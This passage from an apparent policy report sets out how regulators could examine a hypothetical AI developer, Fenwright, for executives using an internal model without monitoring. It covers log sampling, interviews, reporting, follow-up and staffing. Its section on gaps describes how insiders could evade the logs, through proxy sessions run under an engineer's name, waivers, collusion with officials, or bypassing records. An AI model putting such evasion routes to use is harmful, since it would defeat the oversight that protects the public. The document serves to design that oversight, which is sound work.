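An examiner can select an improper session for review and still miss the problem. For example, the log might show that a colleague approved the chief executive's session for "safety testing". To judge whether that was the real purpose, the examiner has to check what the model was asked to do and ask the colleague what they knew when they approved the session.

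Suppose five of 40 executive sessions were improper, and the examiners recognise an improper session half the time when they check it. If they check all 40, they have about a 97% chance of recognising at least one of the five ($1 - 0.5^5$). If they check 20, the chance is about 77%. These figures assume that the examiners' mistakes are unrelated. If the same false explanation covers all five sessions, the examiners will probably believe it every time or not at all, and the chance stays near 50% even if they check everything.

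Two examiners should judge the executives' sessions separately before comparing notes. If they often disagree, the criteria are too vague. If they review a year of sessions without finding even a late approval or a missing form, they may not be looking hard enough.

### Interviewing staff without their managers

The NRC has detailed rules for interviews about safety culture at plants with serious problems. Its assessors choose people at random from staff lists. They plan to interview about 20% of the staff and supervisors in the groups closest to the problem and 10% of those in other large groups, along with the head of every group and all the managers above them. If managers turn up at a session for ordinary staff, the assessors ask them to leave and offer to meet them separately. They also question any substitutes, since a company could send a more loyal employee in place of the one they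 chose.

At Fenwright, the examiners might interview 12 of the 60 people who run the cluster, 18 of the 180 other staff, and ten executives and group heads. They also need to interview people connected with suspicious sessions. If they interviewed only those people, everyone would guess why, but those interviews attract less attention among 30 or so others.

The examiners should interview people one at a time, even though group interviews would save time. The NRC advises against group interviews for sensitive topics or when people worry about confidentiality, and an engineer is unlikely to accuse the chief executive in front of five colleagues. The examiners should let each person bring their own lawyer or adviser, but a lawyer who represents Fenwright shouldn't be in the room.

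Deciding how much anonymity to promise is harder. The NRC tells members of its focus groups that it will destroy its records of who took part. That encourages people to talk, and it makes sense when the aim is to understand a plant's culture. But if Fenwright's examiners hear about a crime, they may need the engineer as a witness. They should explain before the interview starts what they can and can't keep confidential.

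Before the visit, the examiners should read any complaints the authority has received. Inspectors based in the NRC's regional offices must do this for the areas they are about to inspect, but they don't mention it in their reports, which helps protect the people who complained.

Examiners should interview executives last, to keep them from finding out early what the examiners know. Executives need a real chance to explain themselves, and staff complaints about a leader's manner shouldn't count against that leader. The NRC ignores such complaints about individual managers, and requires at least two assessors and two kinds of evidence for each aspect of a plant's culture. A finding against a chief executive should meet the same standard.

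If several employees use the same unusual phrases, or Fenwright offers many substitutes, someone has probably prepared the staff for the interviews.

### Reporting to the board and the authority

The independent directors and the authority should receive the examiner's draft at the same time, before the executives, who should then get a chance to correct factual errors. An examiner would normally show a draft to senior managers first because they can correct mistakes quickly, but at Fenwright this would give the chief executive time to put pressure on witnesses.

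Someone then has to find out how far the problem extends. The OCC generally expects a bank to do this itself once examiners have identified a weakness and its likely cause, which is a sensible way to save public money. But at Fenwright, any employees doing this work would report to the people under suspicion, so either the independent directors should hire outside investigators or the examiners should do the work themselves. If the chief executive controls the board, the authority can't rely on the directors and will have to act alone.

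*Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (2026) proposes that developers give regulators the details of their defences against insiders mainly in confidence. The examiners' full report should also stay confidential, but the public could receive a short statement, such as "examiners checked all 40 executive sessions in the log and found five that broke the company's rules".

Reporting has failed if the directors' minutes contain no discussion of the findings. A finding that gets milder between drafts without new evidence in the file is just as worrying.

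### Following up

Suppose Fenwright promises that no single administrator will be able to switch off the monitoring. The authority could accept a letter confirming the change, ask Fenwright's internal auditors to check, or send its own examiners back. A letter takes almost no effort but proves little. Internal auditors know the systems well, and Gomez and colleagues note that a rapid review can give limited assurance in six to eight weeks. But even good auditors may find it hard to report that their own chief executive has ignored a correction.

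The NRC uses plants' own assessments to help decide where to look, but never to reduce or replace its inspections. The AI authority should treat a company's own assessments the same way. About three months after the report, two examiners should return without warning and watch an administrator, acting alone, try to switch off the monitoring. They should also check every session the executives have had since the last visit.

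A correction has failed if the old problem comes back under a new name, for example if "emergency maintenance" sessions replace the unmonitored ones. If the chief executive's office never records a mistake, the examiners should also ask why. Under the NRC's *Problem Identification and Resolution (PI&R)* (2026), inspectors treat a lack of self-reported problems in one part of a plant as a possible sign that its staff aren't reporting enough.

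### What the plan would miss

The chief executive could ask an engineer, in an unrecorded conversation, to run the model for them. The log would list an ordinary session under the engineer's name. If five of the 4,960 sessions were like this, a random sample of 59 would have only about a 6% chance of including one. An engineer who works on the cluster would have a one-in-five chance of being randomly selected for an interview, and would still have to decide to mention the request.

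Examiners following this plan also can't treat a permitted order as a breach. If Fenwright's rules let the chief executive waive the monitoring, all five sessions could have been allowed. The examiners could count the waivers, describe what the chief executive used them for, and tell the directors that the rule is too weak. They couldn't call the sessions violations unless the law forbade them.

Collusion between the company's leaders and government officials is the hardest problem. Examiners might find in the log that a government employee used the model, but if that employee's superiors can call off the examination, the finding may not reach anyone else. The plan therefore depends on the protections against government misuse of examinations. Examiners could help by sending their report to the inspector general at the same time as they send it to the authority.

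A capable insider might also bypass the records. *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* notes that even leading developers admit they can't yet defend against sophisticated insiders, such as those working with a foreign intelligence service. An examination that finds no misuse would therefore be evidence that Fenwright's leaders didn't misuse the model, but it couldn't rule misuse out.

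### Staff and days

NRC inspections are a useful guide to the effort involved. The new NRC engineering inspection takes two or three inspectors about two weeks, or 175 to 210 hours. The agency allows 5 to 14 hours for a simple sample, such as reviewing a minor design change, and 30 to 45 hours for a complex one. Reviewing an executive's session should usually take about as long as a simple sample, though a suspicious session could take much longer.

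| Task | Hours | Basis |
| --- | --- | --- |
| List the people and map what they can reach | 80 | Two examiners for a week |
| Get the logs and check that they are complete | 120 | Three examiners for a week |
| Check 40 executive sessions | 200 to 560 | The NRC's range for simple samples |
| Check 59 other sessions | 60 | About an hour each |
| Interview 30 staff | 90 | Two examiners for an hour, plus an hour of notes |
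| Interview ten executives and group heads | 60 | The same, with more preparation |
| Write and present the report | 100 | A rough guess |
| Follow up | 80 | The NRC's two-person team on problem-solving takes 64 to 81 hours |
| Total | 790 to 1,150 | |

The whole examination would take one person about 100 to 145 working days. A team of four could do everything except the follow-up in roughly four and a half to seven weeks. Two members should be able to read logs and test systems, and at least one should have experience conducting investigative interviews. If the authority adopted the bank agencies' timetable for technology suppliers, the final report would be ready within 60 days of the closing meeting.

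The first examination would probably take longer, because nobody would have a list of people or a map of permissions to start from. The estimate also leaves out lawyers, training and the custodian's costs. The estimate is slightly less than the roughly 1,250 hours a year that the NRC will spend on a typical nuclear plant after its recent cuts. If each examiner can spend 1,500 hours a year on examinations, an authority covering ten developers would need between five and eight examiners for this work.
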